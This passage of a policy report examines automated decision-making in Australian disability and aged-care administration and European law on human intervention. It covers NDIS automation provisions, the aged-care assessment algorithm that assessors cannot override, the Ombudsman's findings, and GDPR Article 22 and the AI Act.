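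Parliament itself listed four sections, three of which deal with claims, payments and maximum prices. The agency processes over 660,000 claims a day and already used software for a significant number of them, so Parliament gave express authority after the system was running. The memorandum describes automation as necessary because staff could not handle that volume by hand. That argument is persuasive for a claim that simply exceeds the money left in a plan.

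The other listed section, section 33, governs what goes into a participant's plan under the older planning rules. The government says it only intends to sort supports into consistent groups. But the list names the whole of section 33, and the Parliamentary Library reads the power as including approval of older-style plans. A participant comparing the program's work with its mandate would find that the mandate allows much more than the government says it intends.

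### Discretion written out as a list

Section 59B(4) of the bill as introduced let the chief executive automate actions that involve exercising discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind. The House kept this power. Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that explicitly authorised such automation. The older social security clause covers decisions in general and does not specify whether a program may exercise discretion.

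The phrase "state of mind" often refers to something ordinary, because Australian statutes commonly require an official to be "satisfied" of something before acting. Under section 45A, for instance, the agency may pay a claim only if the chief executive is satisfied that the right person made it, in the approved form and in time. A program has no state of mind, so a cautious drafter includes the phrase even when the question is whether a date falls before a deadline.

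Section 59D requires the chief executive to make a "standard operating procedure instrument" for anything evaluative. This is a published list of circumstances and the outcome that must follow from each. The chief executive must be satisfied that the circumstances are objective enough for a program to detect. In the memorandum's illustration, circumstances A to D always lead to yes, E to H always lead to no, and a person decides any case that fits none of them. In practice, the program could immediately approve a cheap piece of equipment that is on a pre-approved list and matches the participant's plan.

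If the rent agency used this method, its director might list "back pay from an earlier year" as a case where the waiver always applies. The program would then pay Ana without an official looking at her file. This is better for her than a general rule that ignores back pay, and it is similar to the Finnish approach.

Brennan and colleagues object that discretion exists to avoid unjust results in cases the rules did not foresee, and that a program which applies fixed categories ignores the unusual features of a person's life. They cite a warning from the New South Wales Ombudsman that an automated system is inconsistent with a statute if officials no longer exercise the discretion the statute gave them. The disability law partly removes that legal obstacle by allowing the chief executive to decide in advance how a determination must "always" come out. The reason for the warning remains, because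 two people who both fit circumstance E may differ in a way nobody listed.

Much then depends on how the chief executive writes the list. Section 59D allows an outcome to depend on a circumstance being absent as well as present. An instrument could therefore provide that a claim fails whenever none of several favourable facts appears in the record, and few cases would then reach a person. The chief executive would have to be satisfied that the refusal is always right, but this condition depends on the chief executive's own belief, and the chief executive also runs the agency that would save staff time.

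Late claims could be an early example. The Parliamentary Library notes that the bill cuts the time for making a claim from two years to 90 days and allows later claims only in exceptional circumstances. The government lists rejecting late claims as one use for the program, because anyone can check objectively whether a claim met the time limit. But rejecting a late claim also means deciding that no exceptional circumstances apply, as with the waiver in Ana's case, and a program cannot tell from a date whether the participant spent those months in intensive care. A carefully drafted instrument would require every late claim that includes an explanation to go to an official.

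Brennan and colleagues wanted Parliament to bar automated discretion except where the result clearly benefits the person. This would have allowed quick approval of cheap equipment while leaving refusals to people. They complained that the original explanation gave only examples of rejected claims. The equipment example in the revised memorandum addresses that complaint, but the law itself treats approvals and refusals alike.

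### Provisions that a minister can add

Section 59C(2) lets the minister extend automation to other provisions of the Act, or of rules made under it, by legislative instrument. If the provision involves discretion or evaluation, the minister must first be satisfied that adding it is "appropriate". Brennan and colleagues point out that this could in theory lead to the automation of the whole scheme. They asked Parliament to delete the power, or at least to exclude discretionary decisions from it and forbid any instrument that in substance reduces rights of review, but the House adopted neither proposal.

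Either house of Parliament can disallow the minister's instrument, which makes section 59C(2) safer than a power to extend the mandate by internal memo. But opponents have to notice the instrument and win a vote to stop it, whereas to amend the Act the government would have to win the votes itself. The minister's instrument determines which powers a program may use. The chief executive's lists under section 59D make the more detailed choice of who gets approved, yet they are subject to a weaker check, because the agency only has to register them and Parliament cannot disallow them.

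The government explains the power as a form of caution. It left some provisions out of the Act because the agency had not yet worked out the full automated process, and the minister can add them once that work is complete. The government is considering automating checks on an applicant's age and residency, and has left open whether to automate parts of the new method for planning people's support. Brennan and colleagues object that if the government cannot yet demonstrate that a system performs properly, Parliament has no basis for allowing it to be authorised later without a new Act.

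Their argument is stronger for planning decisions than for age checks. An applicant's date of birth is seldom disputed, and a program that checks it needs little from Parliament beyond permission. A plan determines how many hours of help someone gets with washing, eating and leaving the house. Both changes would follow the same procedure and face the same test, which is whether the minister thinks them appropriate.

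### One person with the power to correct

Section 59B(7) of the disability law lets the chief executive replace a program's action if satisfied that it was not "correct or preferable". The replacement can take effect from the day of the original action, so a late correction need not cost a participant money. Section 202(2A) forbids the chief executive to delegate this power or any other power over automation. These are the only powers in the Act with an explicit ban on delegation.

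The Parliament of Australia memorandum presents the ban as a guarantee that responsibility stays with senior officials. The ban makes sense for the decision to automate, which affects thousands of people and which a senior official should not be able to blame on a subordinate, but it makes little sense for correcting mistakes. At 660,000 claims a day, an error rate of one in ten thousand would produce 66 mistakes a day, and the same person would have to correct them all.

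Brennan and colleagues predict backlogs and expect small errors to grow into large problems before anyone with authority sees them. They observe that the law does not oblige the chief executive to consider a request to substitute a decision, so a participant would approach the chief executive "as a supplicant". A participant can use the agency's complaints process, but a complaint gives her no right to a new decision. Brennan and colleagues recommended letting ordinary officers substitute decisions, or at least deleting section 202(2A). A narrower amendment could have left the choice to automate with the chief executive and let trained staff correct the results.

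Parliament passed the ban on delegation anyway. The government still expects staff, not the program, to decide claims that need judgment, such as extra payments to participants who have lost money to fraud. But an officer who spots a wrong automated refusal cannot use the substitution power to correct it.

### What happens to review

Under section 59B(11), the chief executive's power to substitute a decision does not limit other rights of review or reconsideration. Brennan and colleagues nevertheless suspected an indirect restriction on internal review, because the law treats a program's decision as the chief executive's and section 100(5A) of the Act stops decision-makers from reviewing their own decisions. If only the chief executive can correct the program, it might seem that nobody inside the agency can review its decisions. In the June article from UTS, Santow and Sacher went further,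 writing that the bill removed regular internal review for automated decisions.

As the government explains them, the provisions do not go that far. Section 59B(6) expressly lets the chief executive review a program's decision despite section 100(5A). Its numbering suggests it was in the bill from the start, since the House's later insertion in section 59D was numbered 5A. The ban on delegation covers only the powers over automation, so a reviewing officer should still be able to do an ordinary internal review. People can also still appeal a program's decision to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which conducts merits review, on the same terms as a decision by a person.

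A gap remains where the Act never gave a right to merits review. According to the memorandum, the law creates no new right there, even if a program now takes an action that an official used to take. The participant can complain or seek judicial review, and the chief executive may substitute a different decision. Brennan and colleagues wanted a guarantee that later rules could not reduce existing rights, but Parliament did not add one.

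In September 2025 the government announced a new way of assessing what support people need, based on a tool called I-CAN version 6. A staff member uses the tool to interview the participant, and the tool then generates the funding and support plan. Under the reported model, staff could no longer amend the plan and could only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. Assessors using the government's aged-care tool already face this restriction. The agency has denied that I-CAN is an automated system, on the grounds that accredited assessors conduct the interviews. Brennan and colleagues reply that a person's involvement makes a process less automated only if that person has real power over the outcome.

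The same reform could weaken review by the tribunal. Consultation papers from January 2026 treated the needs assessment as an input to the plan rather than a decision that a participant could appeal. The tribunal could then only order the agency to reassess the person, not change the plan itself, which would make merits review more like judicial review. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says the new planning method is due to start on 1 April 2027.

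Participants often use this appeal. New tribunal cases against the agency rose by 77% in the 2024–25 financial year, and the original decision changed in 73% of cases, according to figures that Brennan and colleagues take from the tribunal's annual report and press coverage. People tend to appeal when they think they will win, so the 73% does not measure the error rate across the scheme.

### "Some administrative tasks"

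The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told participants in a July fact sheet, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), that the bill would let the agency use computers for "some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments". This fairly describes what the agency seems likely to do first, but it leaves out section 33, the power to automate evaluative judgments and the minister's power to add provisions, which drew the criticism.

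The same fact sheet announced the main change to the automation provisions, which requires the chief executive to publish a proposed list of circumstances on the agency's website seven days before making it. Disability organisations can then read the rules before the program applies them, which Robodebt's recipients never could. Seven days is a short time for a volunteer organisation to work out how a decision tree would treat people with several disabilities, and under the requirement as the government explains it, the chief executive does not have to respond to comments.

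The bill already contained other transparency rules. The agency must publish which provisions it has automated. If the Act requires a notice of a decision, the notice must state that a program made the decision. Brennan and colleagues welcomed these rules but wanted the notice to give the legal and factual basis for the decision as well. A participant who learns only that a computer refused her claim doesn't know which fact to correct.

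A decision remains valid even if the agency fails to give that notice or the chief executive fails to take "all reasonable steps" to keep the program within the law. The chief executive's duty is the Act's closest safeguard against the problem in the Targeted Compliance Framework. The government argues that participants need certainty when the agency processes thousands of automated decisions each day, and points out that courts can still review a decision that breaks some other rule. The validity rule protects people whose payments went through, but it also means that a participant cannot overturn a refusal merely by showing that the agency never tested the software.

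The agency's annual report must describe the kinds of program actions that the chief executive found wrong and the kinds of substitution that followed, but it does not have to state how many there were. Brennan and colleagues asked for independent tests before and after deployment, with published error rates. Without such numbers, outsiders will struggle to tell whether few overrides mean that the program works well or that the chief executive rarely checks its actions.

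The Senate amendments did apply one lesson from Robodebt, though outside the automation provisions. Under the bill, a participant who fails to keep a required record of a paid claim may have to repay the money, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman called a potentially "very blunt instrument". According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, the amendments require the agency to tell participants that a debt exists and why, give them 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover it. People who lack the required record can offer other evidence that they received the service. Robodebt's student with the missing payslips would have had a better chance under these rules, but he would still have needed to open and answer the agency's letter.

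An independent review will examine the amendments, including their effect on rights of review and appeal, but it does not have to cover automation. Government documents give different dates for the review. The revised memorandum says it will start in October 2027, while the July fact sheet places it in 2029. If the later date is right, the new planning method could operate for about two years before the review begins.

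### The missing general law

Recommendation 17.1 was for a framework covering every agency. The Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper in November 2024 and took submissions. According to Brennan and colleagues, by the end of May 2026 the government had released no report or recommendations and had said nothing further in public. Parliament then passed the disability law without a general standard to compare it with.

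Brennan and colleagues argue that a general law would make agencies assess the risks and legal basis of a system before adopting it, whereas at present an agency can start building one and ask Parliament for authority later. The history of the NDIS claims software partly supports this argument. A general law would also spare members of parliament from negotiating notice, testing and appeals in each bill, often in a few clauses of a long text about something else. A later Act could still override the general law, as federal statutes can override section 35a in Germany, but the government would have to state the exception openly.

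In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House of Representatives, put forward a private member's bill on automated decisions by government. Such bills seldom become law in Australia without government support, and the governing Labor Party has a majority in the House. Her bill is still a proposal, and the government has not yet enacted its own framework.

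## The Australian aged-care algorithm that assessors could not override

Since 1 November 2025 an algorithm has set how much government-funded home care an older Australian receives, and the assessor who interviews that person cannot change the result. The disability law at least lets one chief executive replace a program's action. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found current aged-care law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions. The Senate has voted to give them that authority, but the government prefers to let them refer difficult cases to the department.

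### From the interview to a funding level

The program, Support at Home, pays for services that help older people stay in their own homes. A trained assessor visits or calls each applicant and fills in a structured digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), about their physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. Two algorithms then process the answers.

One algorithm assigns a funding classification, with eight levels worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, an explainer from April 2026. A result one level too low can cost a person between $5,300 and $20,000 a year. The other algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how soon the money arrives. Approval does not bring immediate help, and on 30 June 2026 more than 106,000 people were waiting for the level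 of support they had been approved for, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* reports that after the algorithms have run, assessors still help prepare the support plan and approve certain services, within the limits the result sets. They cannot replace an automated decision on eligibility, funding or priority, even if they consider it clinically inappropriate. Their professional judgment therefore affects the outcome mainly through the answers they enter.

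The algorithm that sets funding is rules-based, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). It is therefore one of the hand-coded systems, and a lawyer or clinician could in principle read and check its rules. The harder question is where the rules came from. According to the Hindustan Times explainer, the best method is to assess many people, record the care they then receive, and find out whether that care produced good results for people with different needs. The explainer found no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts used a person's answers to estimate how much support they would need, and experts disagree about such estimates.

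The questionnaire also combines 11 separately validated tools, each with its own error rate. If each tool were right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only about 72% of applicants. Both assumptions are illustrative, and a small error in one tool often would not change an applicant's level. But validating each tool separately does not make their errors cancel out.

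### How the override disappeared

According to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing promised assessors an override function in its early guidance. The government removed the function before the tool went live. Senate estimates hearings, where senators question officials, revealed that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout or consulted providers and consumer advocates about removing the override.

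The department, by contrast, points to 22,000 live trials of the IAT's questions in 2023 and to more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, which it used to adjust the classification algorithm. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the Ombudsman found that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. A trial of the questions can show that assessors understand them and that older people can answer them, but not whether the final rules give the right amount of money when nobody may correct them.

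The Change.org petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* claims that emails released under freedom of information show the department warned the aged care minister, Sam Rae, three days before launch that assessors would have no power to override the algorithm. The claim comes from a campaigner whose partner lost support after a reassessment, and it needs to be checked against the emails.

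Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, described her "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm. She objects to the tool's move from advising to deciding, which is one of the five routes of scope creep. The change came before any applicant received a score, so nobody could compare how the system behaved in public use before and after it.

### The case for a fixed result

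The department says that aged-care funding is limited and that standardisation allocates support consistently and equitably. In December 2024 it awarded $1.5 billion in five-year contracts to the organisations that carry out assessments. Its argument is serious because, if every assessor in those organisations could change the funding level, two people with the same needs could receive different amounts because one had a more generous assessor. An assessor sitting in someone's living room will also find it hard to refuse that person more funding. People who argue well, or whose children do, would probably gain most.

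The argument is stronger when the budget is fixed, because a higher level for one person then means a longer wait for someone the assessor never meets. In her submission *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), the Inspector-General of Aged Care, who oversees the aged-care system, accepts that the tool is meant to deliver consistency. She adds that many of the program's features, including the algorithm, also serve to ration access and limit government spending.

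She means this as a criticism, but any program with a budget has to ration somehow, and a published rule is fairer than the sympathy of individual assessors. But the IAT presents its result as a measure of need. An older woman who gets level 3 cannot tell whether the algorithm calculated that she needs $20,000 less care than she thinks, or whether somebody set the thresholds so that fewer people would reach level 5. A nurse could dispute the first as a clinical judgment, while the second is a spending decision that ministers should defend as one.

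Opponents also doubt that the budget was what limited care. HeadTopics reports that crossbencher Rebekha Sharkie claimed the government underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year. Rae blamed providers for expanding more slowly than expected. If he is right, the main shortage was of carers rather than money, and a higher level for one person could still have meant fewer hours of care for another. But a strict funding algorithm would then have been a poor way to deal with the shortage.

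The algorithm guarantees consistency only in that identical answers lead to identical levels. Two assessors can still enter different answers for the same person. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a report by The Guardian, says the Ombudsman found that the department had not enforced the quality controls in its contracts or checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. Assessors can therefore still vary in the answers they enter, where the variation is harder to see. A ban on changing the result may even add to this variation, because an assessor who is sure the level is wrong can still choose the more severe of two plausible answers. An open override would at least leave a record of the change and the reason for it.

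### What the review figures can and cannot tell

An applicant who disagrees with her level can ask for a review. Liao reports 989 requests in the roughly seven months since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old assessment system. The monthly rate rose tenfold, from about 14 to about 141.

By early June the department had finalised 606 of the requests.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
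|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for in the listed outcomes | 65 | 11% |

The listed outcomes cover only 541 of the 606 finalised requests, leaving 65 unaccounted for. Reviewers changed the decision in 22% of all 606 requests, and in 59% of the 224 that ended with the decision either affirmed or changed. The second figure is the better guide to what happens once a reviewer has considered the substance of a case, although it would drop to 46% if all 65 missing requests ended with the decision affirmed.

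Neither figure is the tool's error rate, because most people who ask for a review think their level is too low. A reviewer may also change a decision because the assessor entered a wrong answer in the questionnaire, which is not the algorithm's error. Or a reviewer may affirm a clinically wrong level because the algorithm applied its rules as written.

The withdrawn requests are the largest group and deserve more attention than they have had. The totals do not show why 215 people withdrew. Some may have obtained a new assessment, and others may have become too ill to continue, moved into a nursing home or died. The Hindustan Times explainer calls the process cumbersome and stressful, and notes that applicants often do not know the reasoning behind the score they want to contest.

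The Inspector-General considers complaints the principal way for participants to assert their rights under the program. But she says complaining burdens the people least able to do it, such as those with dementia, trauma or no family nearby, and starts only after the harm. The Aged Care Act's Statement of Rights places obligations on care providers but no equivalent explicit obligation on the government when it sets the program's rules.

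### Running the algorithm again or replacing its decision

In Australian merits review, a reviewer can affirm a decision, which leaves it unchanged, vary it, which changes part of it, or set it aside, which removes it, usually to replace it with a new decision or send the matter back. The 132 successful applicants therefore got a different outcome from their original one. The errors a review can repair depend on what produced the new outcome.

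Joan Mercer, an invented applicant, has a progressive muscle disease. The assessor recorded that she dresses herself, but her daughter does up every button. A reviewer can correct that answer and run the algorithm again, and Joan may move up a level. The process works well here because the fault was in the data.

Now suppose every answer is right. Joan can still stand and walk to the bathroom, and the algorithm gives her a level and a priority that suit somebody who will still be able to do so next year. Her neurologist expects her to need a hoist in four months. If the rules give too little weight to the speed of decline, rerunning them on the same correct answers will produce the same result, so only a person with the power to replace the decision can help her.

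The second kind of fault has already occurred. According to Liao, the IAT repeatedly failed to detect urgency in people with motor neurone disease, which destroys the nerves that control movement and often progresses quickly. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for them. This system-level override reached everyone with the diagnosis at once, including people who would never have asked for a review. But it covers a single diagnosis, and officials can add pathways only for conditions they have noticed. SocialMag relays a complaint from the Ombudsman's report by a family whose mother has a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs.

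Merits reviewers generally have the same powers as the original decision-maker and apply the same law. If the law sets the funding level at whatever the algorithm returns, a reviewer who accepts all of Joan's answers has no obvious basis for choosing a different level, even if the reviewer thinks the result is absurd. Liao's totals do not separate changes that corrected answers from changes that replaced the algorithm's result. It is therefore unclear whether any of the 132 changes departed from what the algorithm would produce from accurate data, and whether review could help Joan in the second case.

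The escalation pathway that the government added for complex cases has the same limit, as Liao describes it. When the funding does not seem to match a person's needs, assessors can improve the data and run the algorithm again, but the algorithm still determines the funding level. If the original answers were accurate, assessors can get Joan a higher level only by entering less accurate ones, which gives them an incentive to do so.

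### The Ombudsman's report

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened his investigation in April 2026 and published a 104-page report on 26 October. Press accounts agree on its main finding, that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Much of the criticism concerns law. According to Orange City Life, Anderson wrote that the department did not understand key components of the legal framework it had created, "and may still not", and that it had not understood what framework it was meant to create. This failure differs from Robodebt, where the scheme contradicted the statute. In aged care, the law itself bars human correction, so a court that found the department had followed it would have no reason to interfere.

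The report found that public information did not adequately explain how answers become results, and called the IAT a "technological black box". The phrase usually refers to learned models that even experts cannot interpret, but this rules-based algorithm was opaque because the department had not published enough about it. On 6 October, less than three weeks before the report appeared, the department released information about the classification algorithm. Anderson welcomed the release but thought it unclear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce assessment results. That is a sensible test, because an expert who can reproduce a result can also change one answer at a time and find the point at which Joan would have reached the next level.

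The report also found that the department had not complied with the Robodebt inquiry's two recommendations on automated decisions. The department could have carried out much of the first, on transparency and review, on its own. The second was to create an auditing body for the whole government, which the department could hardly do itself, so others share some of the blame for that.

SocialMag reports that, in the Ombudsman's view, the department also did too little with complaints to detect malfunctions. In the language of congressional oversight, the nearly one thousand review requests made in seven months were "fire alarms". The department should have used them to learn which questions, diagnoses or levels kept causing disputes.

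Anderson made ten recommendations. The central one is legislation to let assessment delegates replace a decision when the outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Delegates make the final check on IAT decisions, so the choice would not rest with the interviewer alone. Other recommendations call for a comprehensive review of the legislation on needs assessment and of the rules behind the algorithm, better explanations of how to seek review, and stronger audits. The department "noted" the central recommendation without committing to act on it, and pointed to its narrower escalation process.

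EconoTimes notes that Anderson did not check the algorithm's results for clinical accuracy and gave no figure for how often they were wrong. The Australian Greens' release *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) says the algorithm is "consistently underassessing" need, and the industry body Ageing Australia has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. These examples prove that serious errors happen, but not how often, because nobody collects examples of correct outcomes. The government also cannot infer from the small number of reviews that the tool is accurate. Anderson's argument for an override does not depend on the error rate, because even a very good tool will sometimes produce a result that a clinician can see is wrong, and the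 law leaves that clinician without a remedy.

### The Senate's bill

The shadow minister for aged care, Anne Ruston, introduced the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026, with the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock as co-sponsors. It passed the Senate on 2 July 2026, and The Weekly Source (2026) reports that only Labor voted against it. The Labor government has a majority in the House of Representatives, so the bill cannot become law unless the government decides to support it or some Labor members vote for it anyway.

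The bill would let qualified assessors change the algorithm's output when, in their clinical judgment, it is wrong. It would require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, which is more than the disability law's bare statement that a program made the decision. It would also give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the algorithm's result was wrong.

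That last right is generous, but it could take a lot of assessors' time. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for 53.5 days on average, according to the ANAO page. Every reassessment uses time that an assessor could spend on someone still waiting for a first assessment. Parliament could reduce the problem by letting a delegate correct the old result from the file when nobody disputes the answers.

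As Aged Care Insite describes the bill, assessors could overturn a result if they believe the IAT has under-identified a person's needs or priority. On that description, they could raise results that are too low but not reduce those that are too high, so overrides could only increase total spending. The government could fairly object to this, though better drafting could fix it. Anderson's test of a "clinically inappropriate" outcome, as worded, is not limited to results that are too low, even if in practice few delegates would use it to cut somebody's care.

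In November the Senate committee examining Support at Home also called for an immediate change in the law to permit human intervention at the point of assessment, according to HeadTopics's account of its interim report. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, adds that the committee linked flawed automated scoring to severe delays in care. The committee took evidence for months, which gives its recommendation some weight. But the recommendation is not an independent endorsement of the bill, since the committee's chair, Penny Allman-Payne, is a senator for the Greens, who had co-sponsored the bill.

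### Referral to the department or substitution on the spot

On the morning of the Senate vote, Rae said he would consult on legislation of his own to let the assessor delegate escalate a case to the System Governor, who is the department's Secretary under the Aged Care Act. On 16 October the government announced a new review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to begin in January 2027. In *Coalition wins Senate backing to restore human judgement to aged care assessments*, the opposition member Wallace welcomed the idea of changing assessments in "extenuating circumstances" but wanted the power written into law.

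The existing escalation pathway cannot replace the result. If the department can do so under this route, Joan's second problem would have a solution. Referral also has advantages over letting every delegate decide. A central team sees cases from all over the country, so it can treat similar people alike, and it may notice when repeated referrals about the same disease point to a fault in the rules.

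Referring cases to the department would take longer and move the decision further from people who know the case. The delegate has the assessor's notes and can telephone the assessor the same afternoon, whereas the department has only a file. The department also has a backlog, with 383 of the 989 review requests still open in early June. If delegates referred 1% of 200,000 assessments a year, the department would receive 2,000 more cases, or around eight every working day. A trained team could handle that number, but the Secretary could not do so personally and would need authority to delegate, which the disability agency's chief executive lacks.

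The department would also be judging its own system, with its own budget at stake. Officials looking for "exceptional" cases may ask whether a case is unusual rather than whether the applicant's level is wrong. If the algorithm makes the same mistake for thousands of people, their cases would not be unusual.

Under the plan as Rae described it, the delegate decides whether to escalate, so the override belongs to officials. If the delegate sees nothing wrong, the applicant still has only the ordinary review. Craig Gear, head of the Older Persons Advocacy Network, called the escalation pathway "a sensible approach" but said it had to include independent advocates and that the routes of appeal needed clarification. Anderson doubted that referral to the department would be enough.

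Letting delegates replace the algorithm's level on the spot would solve most of these problems, but it would bring back the department's original problem of differences between assessors. Ordinary checks could limit those differences. Delegates could be required to record the algorithm's level, their own level and the reason for the difference, and the department could audit a sample and compare the contractors. If one organisation raised 30% of its results while the others raised 4%, it would have to explain why. If all of them kept raising the results of people with the same disease, the rules would probably need to change.

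Those records would also show how often trained assessors disagree with the tool. The system produces no routine count of this because assessors have no way to register disagreement. The ban on overrides therefore removes one of the easiest ways to gather evidence about the tool's accuracy, and leaves the department to defend it with trials of earlier versions.

Rae said in March that the tool was "doing a good job", but by October he and the health minister, Mark Butler, had conceded that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right". The government has commissioned an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms, and expects to publish the report and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027. The review could measure how often the system is wrong, for instance by having clinicians assess a random sample of applicants without seeing the algorithm's results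 and then comparing the two. The exceptional-circumstances route is due to open before the review reports, so the department will have to decide which results are exceptional without knowing how common errors are.

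## The European right to human intervention and how seldom reviewers depart from the machine

Australia's aged-care assessors cannot replace the algorithm's result, even when they think it is wrong. By contrast, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions made by software alone and often entitles the affected person to human intervention. That right does little for people unless the reviewer is willing to disagree with the software. Polish employment offices let staff change the computer's result from 2014, and staff reportedly did so in 0.58% of cases.

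### What Article 22 bars and permits

Article 22(1), in *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The refusal Ana received from the invented rent program would qualify, since it settles a legal claim and no official looked at her file.

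The bar has three exceptions. An organisation may leave the decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Government agencies rely mainly on legal authorisation, because they seldom have a contract with claimants, and a claimant who needs the money to pay her rent can hardly consent freely.

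The safeguards differ between these exceptions. Article 22(3), as reproduced in Advisera's *Article 22*, applies only to contract and consent cases, where it guarantees at least the right to obtain human intervention, express one's point of view and contest the decision. A statute that authorises automation must contain "suitable measures", but the article does not list them. Guidance from the Irish Data Protection Commission, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, says only that safeguards "may include" human intervention. A recital in the regulation's non-binding preamble goes further and calls for human intervention in every case.

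Going by the text alone, then, someone refused by a bank's software has a stronger right to human intervention than someone refused by a ministry's. National legislatures can close the gap, as Germany did for tax returns by adding a field where taxpayers can request an official. If a legislature chooses a weaker safeguard, the claimant may have to persuade a court that it is not "suitable".

The word "solely" leaves the same loophole as "entirely" in Germany's section 35a, because an agency can avoid the rule by having an official approve whatever the program proposes. European data-protection authorities have long held that token review does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

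### When a score counts as a decision

Many systems produce a score and leave the formal decision to somebody else. The EU Court of Justice dealt with this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), commonly called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit-reference agency involved. A bank had refused a loan to the applicant, OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score, and the agency described in general terms how it calculated scores but would not disclose the individual factors or their weights.

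Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that Article 22 applies only to a decision about an individual that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The dispute was over whether SCHUFA's score counted as a decision, since it was the bank that refused credit. Nobody doubted that the refusal was serious enough or that SCHUFA's computers produced the score automatically.

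The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. It worried that otherwise the bank could say a person had made the decision and SCHUFA could say it had only done preparatory work, leaving the customer without Article 22's protection. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court relied on the finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation must comply even if nobody invokes the right.

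The ruling narrows one of the gaps in the German and Finnish laws, which cover only the final act of deciding. Suppose a tax office sends Ana's landlord agency a fraud score, and the agency's caseworkers stop the rent supplement of nearly everyone who scores above 80. Section 35a would not apply if a caseworker signed each letter, but the tax office's score might well be a decision under Article 22. A court would still have to settle how far the reasoning extends to a score that stays inside one agency, because the ruling concerned a company, a bank and a customer.

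It would also need to know what caseworkers do with the scores. How often they depart from a score is now potential legal evidence. If they almost never do, the agency looks more like it has handed over the decision to the scoring system. That inference is uncertain, because staff would also have little reason to depart from scores that were nearly always right.

### Britain relaxes the bar while the EU hesitates

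The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Article 22A, in *Automated individual decision-making*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in it. This wording covers decisions that an official signs without looking. However, the minister can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, which gives the government some control over the limits of its own obligations.

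The main change is that British organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions for most decisions. They may automate an important decision if they tell the person about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. Much of the protection therefore now comes after the decision instead of before it and, as in Austria, depends on the person asking for it.

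In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, to rewrite Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also have made clear that a company may automate a contract decision even if a human could have taken it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights organisations, objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Industry groups welcomed the added certainty. The exceptions would have stayed much the same, so the practical effect would have depended on how courts interpreted the new wording in doubtful cases.

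Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council, seem unconvinced. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to national delegations on 20 February. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the draft appears to drop the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22, a result EDRi campaigned for. The draft is not binding, because the Council and the European Parliament must still agree on a final text. For now, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, Article 22 remains in force in the EU but has been repealed in the UK.

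### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves, with its heaviest duties for uses it classes as high-risk. These include AI that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, decide not to use it, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

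Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a decision is based on a high-risk system's output and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22, this right does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it would help Ana even if a caseworker had signed her refusal. But she would still need an appeal or a review to get the money.

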